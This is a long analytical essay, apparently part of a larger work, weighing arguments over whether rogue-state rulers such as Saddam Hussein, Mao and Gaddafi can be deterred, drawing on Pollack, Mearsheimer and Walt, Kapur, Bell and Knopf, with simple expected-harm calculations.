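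Pollack's list includes only occasions when Saddam gambled. It leaves out any when he considered a gamble but held back for fear of the American response, a weakness Pollack could not easily have avoided because such occasions leave little trace. Even a ruler whom threats usually deter would look reckless if judged only by the times they failed. Pollack did address the best-known counterexample, which is that Saddam did not use chemical or biological weapons in the 1991 Gulf War. He told Smyth that deterrence had partly succeeded there but that people had overstated its success.

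His argument is also much narrower than the administration's. He wanted a "very high set of standards" for preventive attack, which he thought Iraq could meet, and he wanted Washington to assure other countries that many more such wars would not follow. In February 2003 he wrote that experts agreed North Korea wanted nuclear weapons for defence against an American attack. "Only Saddam Hussein sees these weapons as offensive," he wrote. He added that Americans had once feared the same of Soviet leaders, but had eventually learned that those leaders were far more conservative. The New York Review of Books found his conclusions much less uncompromising than his subtitle, *The Case for Invading Iraq*. If he was right, Iraq met the test for a preventive attack but North Korea, which Bush had also put in the "axis of evil", did not.

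The argument could be made more broadly. Record suggested that dictatorships built on a personality cult are prone to strategic misjudgement, and frightened advisers are a common hazard wherever the ruler kills people who displease him. But the five attributes of a rogue state don't include this problem, so it would have to be shown country by country, by looking at who talks to the ruler and what happens to those who disagree.

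### A small chance of losing a city

The administration could also argue from the size of the possible loss, without proving much about any ruler's psychology. Even if deterrence would probably work, failure would mean a nuclear explosion in an American city, and perhaps even a small chance of that is too much. "The risks of inaction are far greater than the risk of action," Cheney told the veterans. Record wrote that the administration was seeking "additional insurance" against an attack that might be improbable but would be horrific.

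Let C be the harm if the city is lost and W the harm done by a preventive war. Let q be the chance of losing the city if the United States waits and relies on deterrence, and s the chance of losing it even after going to war. War does less expected harm when

q − s > W / C

Suppose the attack would kill a million people and the war 20,000. Then W / C is 2%, and a 3% chance of attack is enough to justify the war if it would remove the danger entirely. The risk also adds up over time, so a ruler with a 1% chance of attacking each year has about an 18% chance of attacking within twenty years, if nothing else changes. This explains why people who thought Saddam would probably never use a bomb could still favour war.

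The result then depends on s and W. If the war kills 200,000 people, the threshold rises from 2% to 20%. A war can also cause the attack it is meant to prevent, because it gives a ruler with nothing left to lose a reason to use whatever weapons he has. Bush acknowledged that an Iraqi regime facing its end might "attempt cruel and desperate measures". Record cites a CIA assessment that Saddam, if convinced that he could not deter an American attack, might help Islamist terrorists strike the United States with WMD as a last chance for revenge. If that adds 3 percentage points to s, a 3% chance of attack no longer justifies even the less deadly war.

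Rice's rule that the risks of waiting must "far outweigh" the risks of action is this inequality with a safety margin, and applying it requires comparing the two. Cheney told the veterans that the risks of waiting were larger. He rejected the idea that a war would cause greater trouble in the region, but he did not estimate the losses it would bring.

The argument from stakes also applies to many states besides rogue ones. Record asked whether the Bush doctrine would have justified attacking the Soviet Union before its first nuclear test in 1949, or China before its own in 1964, since both met the new definition of a rogue state. Americans did propose preventive war against both, and the political scientist Richard Betts, whom Record quotes, judged that their arguments "proved terribly wrong". A defender of the doctrine can correctly reply that surviving a gamble doesn't prove the odds were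 good, but he still needs an estimate of q for Iraq that was clearly higher than a reasonable estimate for Stalin or Mao would have been. The argument from stakes therefore still depends on a judgement about the leader's character, which it seemed to avoid.

Cheney also predicted that many of the critics who wanted to wait until Saddam had a nuclear weapon would then argue that it was too late to act because he had one. He was probably right. A preventive war becomes far more dangerous once the enemy has the bomb, which gives a government a reason to decide early but doesn't settle whether it should attack.

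### Premises that evidence could test

Much of the case rests on claims about how particular people and governments behave.

| Premise | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Rogue rulers take greater risks than Soviet leaders did | Their decisions in crises, set beside Soviet ones, including the decision to put missiles in Cuba |
| They treat WMD as weapons of choice | Whom they have used WMD against, and whether the victims could retaliate |
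| Saddam's advisers kept bad news from him | Iraqi government records and the testimony of his officials |
| A ruler would give WMD to terrorists | The conduct of states that had both WMD and terrorist clients |
| A nuclear weapon makes a ruler bolder | A state's behaviour before and after it acquires one |
| Iraq was rebuilding its WMD programmes | Inspections |

Two people could agree on every row of the table and still disagree about the war, because evidence cannot determine how much risk of losing a city a government should accept, or how many foreigners it may kill to reduce that risk.

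In 2002 the public could check only some of these claims, because Iraqi records were in Baghdad and UN inspectors did not return until that autumn. On *Meet the Press*, Cheney estimated that the United States had perhaps 10, 20 or 30 percent of the evidence about Iraq's weapons, and said that "we have to assume there's more there than we know". His reason was that before the 1991 war, when he was defence secretary, analysts had told him that Saddam was at least five years from a nuclear weapon, but inspectors later concluded that it might have been a year or less. Cheney allowed for that error in 2002, and the search after the invasion showed that he had overestimated Iraq's weapons.

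## The case that rogue leaders are deterred like other rulers

Many Americans who opposed invading Iraq in 2002 still believed that Saddam Hussein could not be deterred. They wanted UN inspectors, backed by the threat of war, to keep him from getting nuclear weapons. The political scientists John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt thought that they and the advocates of war were both wrong about deterrence. In *Can Saddam Be Contained?* (2002), they argued that the United States could contain even a nuclear-armed Iraq, as it had contained the Soviet Union. They wrote that this would work even if Saddam was neither decent nor especially clever, because "it only takes a leader who wants to remain alive" and stay in power.

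Record argued that rogue states in general can be deterred. Unlike terrorist groups, they have assets that an enemy can destroy, and he found that none had ever used WMD against an enemy capable of devastating retaliation. He also pointed out that Cold War deterrence aimed to stop states from using nuclear weapons, not from acquiring them. He saw little reason to fight a war to keep states from acquiring these weapons if threats could prevent their use.

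The theorist Kenneth Waltz welcomed the spread of nuclear weapons, a position few strategists shared, and later argued that a nuclear-armed Iran would stabilise the Middle East, as the historian Francis Gavin recalls in *How Dangerous?* (2020). Avey (2023) describes the theory behind such views, which holds that new nuclear states will behave like the old ones because they face the same constraints. On this theory, a ruler's situation matters more than his character, because nuclear retaliation would be ruinous for almost anyone.

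### Survival in office

Mearsheimer and Walt responded to Pollack's description of Saddam as "unintentionally suicidal" by pointing out that he was starting his fourth decade in power. They wrote that if he was suicidal, his survival instincts must have been even stronger. They also interpreted his two wars as calculated responses to Iraq's weakness.

But a long career can result from luck. Pollack counted five adventures that nearly destroyed Saddam. A ruler with an even chance of surviving each of five gambles has about a 3% chance of surviving them all, so with enough reckless dictators, a few will last for decades.

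Survival is still some evidence of prudence. Suppose half of all rulers are careful and survive a crisis 90% of the time, while the other half are reckless and survive 50% of the time. After five crises, about 59% of the careful rulers and 3% of the reckless ones remain, so about 19 in 20 survivors are careful. However, this calculation assumes that both kinds of ruler face the same number of crises, and a ruler who provokes five crises is probably not careful.

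A ruler's long tenure also mostly reflects skill in domestic politics, such as spotting a disloyal general, which doesn't make him good at judging what Washington will do. His tenure is better evidence that he wants to survive than that he understands foreign threats.

Mearsheimer and Walt can reply that a nuclear threat is easy to understand. Before invading Kuwait, Saddam had to guess whether the United States would fight and how well his own army would do. He would need far less information to foresee the consequences of a nuclear attack on an American city. Gavin attributes similar reasoning to Waltz and the political scientist Robert Jervis. In their view, very few political goals are worth a nuclear war, so states may press a claim but will back down well before it leads to one. This answers Pollack well if the act is a direct nuclear attack, but less well if the ruler can plausibly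 hope that nobody will retaliate.

### Nuclear blackmail

The Bush administration feared that Saddam would use a nuclear bomb to extort concessions. Mearsheimer and Walt replied that nuclear blackmail works only when neither the target nor its allies have nuclear weapons. If either does, the blackmailer can't carry out his threat without being destroyed, so the target has no reason to believe it. The Soviet Union had more than 40,000 nuclear weapons at its peak, but Mearsheimer and Walt claimed that it never managed to blackmail the United States or its allies and "did not even try to do so".

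The last part of that claim is too strong. Starting in 1958, Khrushchev tried to force the Western powers out of West Berlin, and Gavin doubts that the Berlin crisis would have happened in a world without nuclear weapons. He adds that declassified documents show leaders found it hard to resist trying nuclear blackmail. Khrushchev's failure supports Mearsheimer and Walt's view that such blackmail doesn't work, but a ruler may still attempt it, and the attempt can cause a dangerous crisis.

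A nuclear-armed Saddam might also have invaded Kuwait again and threatened to use his bomb if American troops came to expel him. Mearsheimer and Walt thought this threat would be empty too, because a ruler who had to choose between withdrawing and dying would almost certainly withdraw. But Washington would have to make clear that its troops would not go on to Baghdad. They admitted that a bomb would make Washington much more hesitant to remove him from power, and thought this was the main reason he wanted one.

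American planners had worried about being deterred in this way long before. In *Military Aspects of a Study of the Implications of a Communist Chinese Nuclear Capability* (1963), B. F. Jaeger and M. Weiner warned that a Chinese bomb could put political pressure on the United States to limit its response in a war. Gavin thinks this kind of worry explains much of American policy. In his view, officials always believed in deterrence, but they understood that even a weak state could use it against them, and they wanted to keep their freedom to act. If he is right, a government can have a strong motive to keep a ruler from getting the bomb even when it knows it can deter that ruler from using it.

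### Cruelty to people who cannot retaliate

Advocates of war often cited Saddam's use of chemical weapons against Iran and against Iraq's own Kurds. Mearsheimer and Walt called this record deplorable but noted that none of the victims had similar weapons to retaliate with. If Saddam gassed only people who couldn't respond in kind, he may have been paying close attention to the chance of punishment.

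Mearsheimer and Walt also noted that the United States supported Iraq during these attacks and supplied it with satellite images of Iranian troop positions. In October 1989, about a year after Saddam gassed the Kurds, the first President Bush signed a directive calling for normal relations with Iraq. Mearsheimer and Walt inferred that officials had correctly judged Saddam unlikely to use such weapons against America. The officials may have cared little about the victims, so their calm is weak evidence that Saddam could be deterred.

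Record found that no rogue state had used WMD against an enemy able to retaliate. This is stronger evidence, although few rogue states have had both the weapons and a reason to use them against such an enemy. A ruler's cruelty does affect which threats will work, since a ruler who gasses his own citizens may not be deterred much by a threat to his cities.

### Giving a bomb to terrorists

Cheney's argument that a state could attack through terrorists and escape blame applies even to a ruler who fears retaliation. Mearsheimer and Walt first replied that Saddam had spent over twenty years, at great cost and risk, trying to get a bomb, and that if he gave one to al-Qaeda he would lose all control over when and where it was used. Even the Soviet Union had refused to give nuclear weapons to China, a fellow communist state that asked repeatedly.

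The two authors also thought that Saddam could never be sure of escaping detection, or of being spared if Washington merely suspected him. They wanted the United States to warn him that it might hold him responsible for a terrorist attack with WMD even without proof. The warning would make punishment seem more likely to him, but it could also weaken his reason to keep his own weapons under control, since he might be destroyed for someone else's attack anyway.

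In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press tested whether a state could expect to remain anonymous if it gave terrorists a nuclear weapon. They accepted that the fear of an anonymous attack was logically sound, and looked at how often investigators had identified the group behind past terrorist attacks. Their International Security policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, gives a rate of 73% for high-casualty attacks. Lieber and Press found that the rate was 97% for attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally.

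After identifying the group, the victim also has to connect it to a state. Lieber and Press thought this would be simple because few states sponsor terrorism and few groups have several sponsors. Suppose investigators identify the group 73% of the time and connect it to its sponsor in three-quarters of those cases, and the victim then retaliates 90% of the time. The sponsor would face about a 49% chance of punishment. In the earlier table, that would deter the ruler who fears punishment (deterred at 9%) and the one who feels little of it (33%), but not the one who thinks he may lose power anyway (55%).

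The data come from ordinary terrorism, in which groups often want credit for their attacks. A state that gave terrorists a nuclear weapon would try much harder to hide its role, so the chance of exposure could be lower than these data suggest. The number of potential suspects has also grown. In 2013 Lieber and Press wrote that Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism with nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. The United States put North Korea back on its terrorism list in 2017, and by 2025 Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60% for several bombs if enriched further.

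Lieber and Press doubted that uncertainty about who sponsored an attack would protect the sponsor. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism?* quotes their example of an attack on Israel by Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran supports. They asked whether anyone could imagine Israel's leaders holding back from harsh retaliation against Tehran because of "lingering doubts about sponsorship". Israel probably would not hold back, though the argument is strongest when there is one obvious suspect.

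Others replied that a deliberate handover was not the only danger. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2013) argued that the threat of nuclear terrorism remained even if states had little incentive to give weapons away. Litwak, in the Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, noted that terrorists could also benefit from a state's negligence, and counted 26 countries with weapons-grade material in civilian stocks. Threatening a ruler can't deter a theft he didn't choose, though it can encourage him to guard his stocks. A ruler who gave terrorists a bomb can also claim that they stole it.

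### Mao's China as a precedent

Defenders of deterrence often point out that Americans once had the same fears about much stronger enemies. Gavin recounts that as early as 1947 a nuclear world war with the Soviet Union seemed all but inevitable, though expecting war is not quite the same as believing that the enemy can't be deterred. Mao Zedong's China is the closer parallel. According to Gady (2017), officials under both John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson saw it as extremist and irrational, and believed that containment and deterrence would not work on it.

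Mao's China fought American troops in Korea, attacked India and threatened Taiwan. Mao talked casually about surviving a nuclear war, and his policies starved tens of millions of his own people. Gavin considers Mao's China "far more 'rogue'" than Iraq, Iran or North Korea.

William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the American debate over China's nuclear program from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). One adviser recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be the worst event of the 1960s. Kennedy wondered aloud about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the facilities. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff answered a Pentagon request for ways to press China into signing a nuclear test ban. Their options ran from propaganda to a tactical nuclear strike, but their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, called the open use of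 force "unrealistic". The chiefs thought it would be much more effective with Soviet cooperation.

In July, Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and predicted that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained", because those who lacked such weapons shouted the loudest. In September, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, came to Washington to propose a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether the Chinese wouldn't shoot down the planes carrying the 300 to 500 men.

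All this happened before Kennedy had seen a thorough study of what a Chinese bomb would change. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, finished one that autumn. He reasoned that China was "exceedingly unlikely" to use nuclear weapons first unless the mainland came under serious attack, because American weapons could reach China but Chinese weapons could not reach the United States. He expected the trouble to be mainly political, since neighbouring states might move closer to Beijing. George Rathjens, an arms control official, later objected that losing two or three top cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar loss would hurt China. If so, even a small Chinese force might eventually have given Beijing an advantage in a crisis.

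Johnson's second study, in April 1964, dealt with the attack itself. He warned that American intelligence might have missed some targets, that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and that a successful strike would gain perhaps four or five years before China rebuilt, probably underground. On 15 September the president's senior advisers decided it would be better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". President Johnson agreed, and China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

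The title of The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) overstates the planner's role. Work on military options continued for months after his first study, and Burr and Richelson also cite Moscow's refusal to help, the president's aversion to a war with China and possibly the coming election as reasons the United States did not attack.

The warning about intelligence turned out to be right. American analysts expected a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor at Baotou. China instead used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which the planner had described as "incomplete and possibly incompleteable". A commando raid on Baotou alone would have left that plant standing.

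After China acquired nuclear weapons, it promised never to use them first, built far fewer than it could have, and within a decade was aligned with the United States against the Soviet Union. In *Article Review 1*, a review of Gavin's "Same As It Ever Was", Mueller (2010) agrees with Gavin that China became, if anything, "less aggressive and more mature". Burr and Richelson conclude that the officials who had predicted that China would be cautious were far more accurate than Kennedy.

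The record has some exceptions. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on an island in the Ussuri River, although the Soviet Union had a vastly larger nuclear arsenal. That August, Moscow threatened China's nuclear facilities. The fighting stayed limited, but Mao had been willing to kill a nuclear superpower's soldiers. The fear that other countries would follow China in building nuclear weapons also partly came true. Gavin lists Japan, Australia and Indonesia among the countries that never did, but India tested a nuclear device in 1974.

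Mao looked irrational to well-informed officials, yet he avoided nuclear war for the rest of his life. China's case is good evidence against inferring from a regime's brutality and rhetoric that nothing will deter it, but it doesn't prove that the next such ruler will behave as Mao did.

### Near-disasters

The Cold War is a less comforting precedent if the superpowers survived it partly by luck. Gavin concedes that its crises were often far more dangerous than people had thought, and that both sides experienced terrifying accidents and false alarms. In September 1983, for example, Soviet satellites indicated an American missile launch, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm.

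Mueller thinks historians exaggerate the danger. He argues that Soviet leaders never contemplated direct aggression of Hitler's kind, so nuclear weapons had essentially nothing to deter. If he is right, the Cold War was less frightening, but it is also poor evidence for deterrence, because a threat can't have stopped an attack that Soviet leaders never intended. Mearsheimer and Walt's argument requires the Soviet Union to have been both dangerous, which Mueller disputes, and reliably deterred, which Gavin's account casts doubt on.

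Neither account suggests that rogue rulers respond less to threats than other leaders do. A false alarm can mislead a cautious president as easily as a reckless dictator. The danger may be greater in a new nuclear state. It has few weapons and fears losing them all to a first strike, so it has less time to check a warning. That risk is a reason to want fewer nuclear states even if every ruler can be deterred from a deliberate attack. Gavin agrees that fewer nuclear weapons would probably be better, but doubts that force is a good way to reduce their number.

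### A ruler facing overthrow

Mearsheimer and Walt made one large exception. They saw no reason for Saddam to attack the United States or its allies with WMD "unless his survival is threatened", but thought he might well launch whatever he had if American forces threatened it. They likewise saw no reason for him to arm al-Qaeda unless his survival was at risk. George Tenet, the CIA director, had told Congress much the same in October 2002.

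One of Mearsheimer and Walt's arguments against the war was that an invasion would create the one situation in which they expected Saddam to use WMD. The same reasoning limits what deterrence can do, because a threat to remove a ruler restrains him only while he believes that holding back will save him. That was hard to believe in Iraq, where regime change had been official American policy since 1998. Even if Washington promises not to invade, it can't promise a ruler that his own generals won't overthrow him.

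## The case that deterrence works for some acts and not others

Pollack and his critics were often arguing about different acts. Pollack mainly feared that Saddam Hussein would invade or bully his neighbours once he had a bomb to deter the United States. Mearsheimer and Walt were most confident that he wouldn't use the bomb against a country able to destroy him, which could be true even if Pollack was right.

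A middle position between the two camps holds that whether a leader can be deterred depends on the act, the country making the threat and what the leader expects if he holds back. The country matters because an American threat to retaliate for an attack on an American city is easier to believe than a promise to risk such an attack to defend Kuwait. Most of the dispute is about four acts.

| Act | What the ruler is likely to expect | Prospects for deterrence |
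|---|---|---|
| Unprovoked WMD attack on a state that can retaliate | Retaliation that ends his rule | Good |
| Limited aggression behind a nuclear shield | A restrained response, because the victim fears nuclear war | Mixed |
| Deniable attack through a proxy | Doubt about who was responsible, and a limited response | Poor for ordinary terrorism, better for handing over WMD |
| Use of WMD when overthrow is near | Death or prison whether he attacks or not | Poor |

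Israel's arsenal may have deterred Egypt from a chemical attack, but it didn't deter a limited war. Knopf recalls that Western leaders compared Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, to Hitler, and that Egypt used chemical weapons in Yemen in the 1960s. Neither Nasser nor his successor, Anwar Sadat, used them against Israel, which could retaliate, perhaps with nuclear weapons from 1967. But in 1973 Sadat attacked Israeli forces in the occupied Sinai with conventional weapons.

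### Tailored deterrence in US policy

The Department of Defense adopted a version of this view in its *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2006), which announced a move from "one size fits all" deterrence to "tailored deterrence", with different approaches for advanced military competitors, regional states with WMD and terrorist networks. The acts to deter included WMD use, terrorist attacks and "opportunistic aggression". That December, military planners summarized the idea as "Deter adversary X from taking action Y, under Z circumstances" (quoted in Knopf).

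The idea was older than the term, since Jimmy Carter's nuclear strategy threatened what Soviet leaders valued most, including the structures that kept the Communist Party in power. American planners had once worried about how to deter Soviet leaders too, which the Bush administration tended to forget when it contrasted Soviet leaders with rogue rulers.

The administration also relied on deterrence while disparaging it in public. In June 2006, as North Korea prepared to test a long-range missile, William Perry and another former Clinton official called for a strike on the launch site. The administration refused, and some officials told the *New York Times* that they expected deterrence to work. After North Korea's first nuclear test that October, Bush warned that he would hold the country "fully accountable" if it passed nuclear weapons or material to anyone else.

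Knopf thinks these positions were more consistent than they look. Officials wanted a general reputation for toughness, and attacking one state could add to it even if they had given up on deterring that state. Before the Iraq war, one official said that talking openly about preemption had "a deterrent element for the bad guys".

Knopf also warns against tailoring threats too closely to individual leaders. The political psychologist Jerrold Post had suggested that threats to Kim Jong Il's hedonistic lifestyle, which included expensive cognac, would work particularly well on him. Knopf doubts that Washington needs anything so personal, because most dictators want to live and stay in power. He proposes that it announce that if any state uses WMD or gives them to terrorists, the United States will invade, remove its rulers and put them on trial. Nuclear retaliation would remain a backup. In return,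 Washington would promise not to overthrow rulers who did neither, unless it had intelligence that they were about to use WMD.

This pairs a clear threat with a clear promise. But the threat to invade is much more convincing against a state without nuclear weapons than against one that could use them in response.

### The nuclear shield and the Kargil war

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described what scholars now call the stability-instability paradox. If two nuclear powers both think a conventional war is unlikely to turn nuclear, they have less to fear from starting one. Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, explains why this worried NATO. The Soviet Union seemed to have the stronger army in Europe, and Moscow might doubt that Washington would risk its own destruction to save West Germany. The United States therefore stationed troops and short-range nuclear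 weapons in Europe, partly to make a Soviet invasion more likely to lead to nuclear war.

The usual modern example is Kargil. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control that divides Kashmir and occupied a strip 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a 150-kilometre front. The intruders were soldiers of Pakistan's Northern Light Infantry, supported by some insurgents, though Pakistan claimed they were irregular fighters. About eight weeks of fighting killed more than 1,000 combatants. India fought to expel them without crossing the line itself, and Pakistan withdrew under American pressure.

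Most scholars blamed the Kargil conflict on the stability-instability paradox, but Kapur argues that the paradox can't explain it. Pakistan was the weaker side, with about half as many active troops and combat aircraft as India. If nuclear war had been very unlikely, India could have answered with a full-scale invasion and eventually won. Pakistan could risk its incursion because a full-scale war might well have turned nuclear, which gave India a reason to keep the fighting small. The danger of nuclear war might also bring in foreign mediators, who could get Pakistan a better deal over Kashmir than it could get alone.

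Even a small chance of escalation can deter India. Suppose India values a successful invasion of Pakistan at 10 and a nuclear war at −1,000. It is then better off holding back if it puts the chance of nuclear war above about 1%. The same arithmetic deters a nuclear attack, but here it protects the aggressor, Pakistan. But if even a small incursion were likely to bring nuclear war at once, Pakistan wouldn't dare to make one.

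Kapur's version fits rogue states better than the Cold War version does, because they are far weaker than the United States. They would gain from a real risk that a war could turn nuclear, and their rulers could have reason to exaggerate that risk.

It is less certain that nuclear weapons explain India's restraint in 1999. India was winning on its own side of the Line of Control, and its restraint earned it international sympathy. India has since become bolder, bombing a target inside Pakistan in 2019 and striking several sites there in May 2025 after gunmen killed tourists at Pahalgam in Kashmir. It did so even though Pakistan's nuclear arsenal had grown, so the arsenal protects Pakistan less than it seemed to in 1999.

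### What states do after getting the bomb

Officials who fear that a state could use nuclear weapons as a shield often say that the weapons "embolden" their owners. The political scientist Mark Bell thought the word covered too many different things. *Beyond Emboldenment* (Bell 2015) separates six kinds of behaviour that nuclear weapons can make easier, and *Nuclear Opportunism*, a chapter of his later book, defines them and gives examples.

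| Behaviour | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression | Pressing harder in an existing dispute | Pakistan over Kashmir |
| Expansion | Taking on new interests | The United States after 1945 |
| Independence | Acting without an ally's support | France leaving NATO's command structure |
| Bolstering | Strengthening an ally | China helping Pakistan's nuclear programme |
| Steadfastness | Backing down less often when challenged | Britain in the Middle East |
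| Compromise | Accepting less in an existing dispute | No clear case |

Bell found that Britain became more steadfast, more independent of the United States and more willing to bolster weaker allies, but not more aggressive or expansionist. Critics have replied that his own evidence shows limited British aggression in the short term.

*Nuclear Opportunism* predicts which states will use the bomb for aggression: those that face a serious threat to their territory or are already at war when they get it. The five cases that qualify are the United States during the Second World War, Israel, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa, for example, became more willing to escalate its war in Angola once it had the bomb because it was less afraid of Soviet intervention.

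Only North Korea was on Washington's lists of rogue states. If Bell is right, a government's insecurity predicts nuclear-backed aggression better than the brutality and lawlessness that the White House emphasised in 2002. But he defines aggression broadly, to include harsher rhetoric and larger deployments as well as incursions like Kargil. There are also only about ten nuclear states, too few to test a theory with several branches.

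### Proxies

Threats have often failed to stop states from sponsoring ordinary terrorism. Pakistan armed and trained insurgents in Indian Kashmir for years, and Iran built much of its regional strategy on armed groups such as Hezbollah. Each attack is usually too small to justify a major war, and the sponsor can deny having ordered it.

States that support militant groups appear to have stopped short of giving them WMD. Knopf points out that Pakistan did not let nuclear weapons reach the militants it supported, even while the network run by its scientist A. Q. Khan was selling nuclear technology to other states. Writing in 2008, he also found no public evidence that any Middle Eastern state had given chemical weapons to Hezbollah or a Palestinian group for use against Israel. Fear of retaliation may explain this restraint, but so may reluctance to lose control of the weapons, and the record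 doesn't show which.

Bush tried to strengthen that restraint by warning North Korea in 2006, and his administration also paid for research on tracing nuclear material to its source. But officials privately admitted that they would hesitate to retaliate against Russia or Pakistan if material leaked from either country to terrorists. The threat was therefore more believable against a small enemy such as North Korea than against two of the countries where a leak was most worrying.

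### Why threats fail without assurance

Knopf thinks Bush's talk of regime change and preventive attack weakened American threats because it undercut the promise to leave compliant states alone.

Deterrence also requires a promise to withhold the punishment if the ruler holds back, which makes it awkward to threaten the same punishment for two different acts. If Washington threatens to remove a ruler for invading his neighbour, he may decide not to invade. But if he invades anyway and believes he will be removed for it, the same threat can't stop him from using nuclear weapons during the war. The promise that Mearsheimer and Walt proposed, not to go on to Baghdad, would have given him a reason not to use them, because he could still have kept power.

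Libya is the best-known case of a promise that other rulers came to doubt. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Supporters of the Iraq war, which had begun nine months earlier, said the war had frightened him into agreeing. Jentleson and Whytock's *Who “Won” Libya?* also examines the part played by diplomacy, including secret talks that began late in Clinton's presidency, and by Libya's own politics and economy. If the talks mattered, Gaddafi responded to an offer as well as a threat.

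In March 2011, when Gaddafi was using force against an uprising, the UN Security Council authorised "all necessary means" to protect civilians. An American-led coalition began bombing two days later. The campaign lasted seven months, and rebels killed Gaddafi near its end. Ifri's *Winning in Libya* (2013) notes that the UN resolutions did not call for regime change but that many political leaders wanted it. *A Model Humanitarian Intervention?* disputes the usual account of both the violence before the intervention and NATO's eventual pursuit of regime change.

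Western governments could say that they had not broken their bargain with Gaddafi, since it concerned weapons and they intervened over his treatment of Libyans. That distinction would not reassure another dictator, who might also have to put down a revolt. Common Dreams (2013) reported that North Korea felt Gaddafi's fate vindicated its decision to build a bomb.

It isn't clear that keeping his nuclear programme would have saved Gaddafi. He had no nuclear weapon in 2003 and might not have had one by 2011. A bomb might have kept NATO away, but it would have been little use against rebels in his own cities. Still, other rulers may be put off disarming if they simply believe that it made him easier to attack. Suppose a ruler values better relations with the West at 10 and staying in power at 100. Disarming is then not worth it if he thinks it raises his chance of overthrow by more than 10 percentage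 points.

Libya's example weakens compellence more than it weakens deterrence, because it gives a ruler a reason to keep his weapons but not to use them while he feels safe.

### Is a shield reason enough to strike?

Hawks can accept all these distinctions and still favour a preventive attack, to stop even a sane and careful ruler from getting weapons that would protect him. Knopf counts this worry among the motives for the preemption doctrine.

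This is a serious argument, but it gives less reason for preventive war than the fear of losing a city does. In the earlier example, a preventive war that killed 20,000 people was worth fighting to remove a 3% chance of a million deaths. A conflict like Kargil kills about 1,000, so the preventive war would have to prevent more than 20 of them to save lives overall. The hawks' best reply is that a limited war can turn nuclear. If each limited war had a 2% chance of killing a million people, its expected toll would be about 21,000. That is only slightly more than the toll of the preventive war, which would therefore save lives overall only if the ruler were otherwise almost certain to start a limited war.

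The United States can also make limited aggression harder by stationing troops in a threatened country, as it did in Cold War Europe. The troops make a quick conquest less likely and guarantee that an invader has to fight the United States. Keeping them there costs money and ties them up for years, but it doesn't require starting a war.

Sceptics think hawks exaggerate how often nuclear weapons make states aggressive. Bell's study of Britain supports the sceptics, and so does the outcome of Kargil, where Pakistan gained no territory. But Britain was mostly defending what it already had, whereas hawks worry about rulers who want to change borders. Pakistan did want to change borders, and tried to within a year of its nuclear tests. Even Waltz conceded, in a line Kapur quotes, that nuclear weapons "tempt countries to fight small wars".

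## Whether deterrence depends on rational leaders

In 1971 the Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror published *Crazy States*, a book about governments that use modern weapons in pursuit of extreme aims. *Iran as a ‘Crazy State’*, a Middle East Forum advocacy article that applies his label to Tehran, quotes his warning that such a state "can behave rationally in the instrumental sense". He was describing states that can choose very effective means to their crazy ends, not mad rulers.

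Dror compared states on six dimensions. Jablonsky (1991) assessed Nazi Germany on the same six in *Strategic Rationality Is Not Enough*, a study for the US Army War College.

| Dimension | Question | Hitler's Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | How much harm do its aims do to others? | Conquest in the east and the murder of the Jews |
| Commitment | What will it sacrifice for them? | A great deal, though Hitler avoided tax rises for fear of unrest |
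| Attitude to risk | Does it prefer dangerous policies? | He often saw little risk where his generals saw a lot |
| Means-ends reasoning | Do its methods suit its aims? | Often in the 1930s, less so later |
| Style | Does it respect diplomatic norms? | Deception, subversion and staged rages |
| Capability | How much can it do abroad? | A powerful army and badly coordinated arms programmes |

A leader can have monstrous goals and still reason well about how to reach them. In August 1939 Hitler signed a pact with the Soviet Union, whose ideology he hated, because the pact would help him attack Poland. In September 1940 he postponed the invasion of England after his staff reported that Germany did not control the air over the Channel.

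Clifton and Lustick (2026) write in *Israel Justified Its Wars by Calling Enemies “Crazy”* that Dror wanted normal states to stop relying on deterrence against crazy ones and be ready to attack first. Middle East Forum describes a wider range of options in his book, including occupying the crazy state, stirring up a revolt, bargaining for time, and even capitulating.

Clifton and Lustick, who are hostile to Dror, argue that his criteria now fit Israel better than its enemies. They also report that the Hebrew edition of his book, published at the end of 1973, just after Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel, added a chapter describing virtually all Arab states and movements as crazy, partly crazy or liable to become so. Yet Egypt signed a peace treaty with Israel in 1979. A label that covers most of a region's governments doesn't help much in predicting which of them will ignore a threat or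 refuse a deal.

Writers also use the main terms in conflicting ways. Beres and Chain (2012), in *Israel and Iran at the eleventh hour*, call a leadership "irrational" if it values some goals above national survival, and they think Israel could still deter it. They use "crazy" only for a state that is wholly unpredictable, and their "irrational" state is close to what Dror calls "crazy".

### What the theory assumes

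Rational deterrence theory requires much less of a leader than the word "rational" suggests. He has to rank outcomes consistently and respond when the consequences of an act become worse for him. If he preferred war to peace, peace to surrender and surrender to war, nobody could design a threat to deter him, because he would always prefer another outcome to the one he chose. But he doesn't have to be kind or well informed, or even care whether his country survives. The earlier inequality uses his own estimates, so it applies even if they are strange or wrong.

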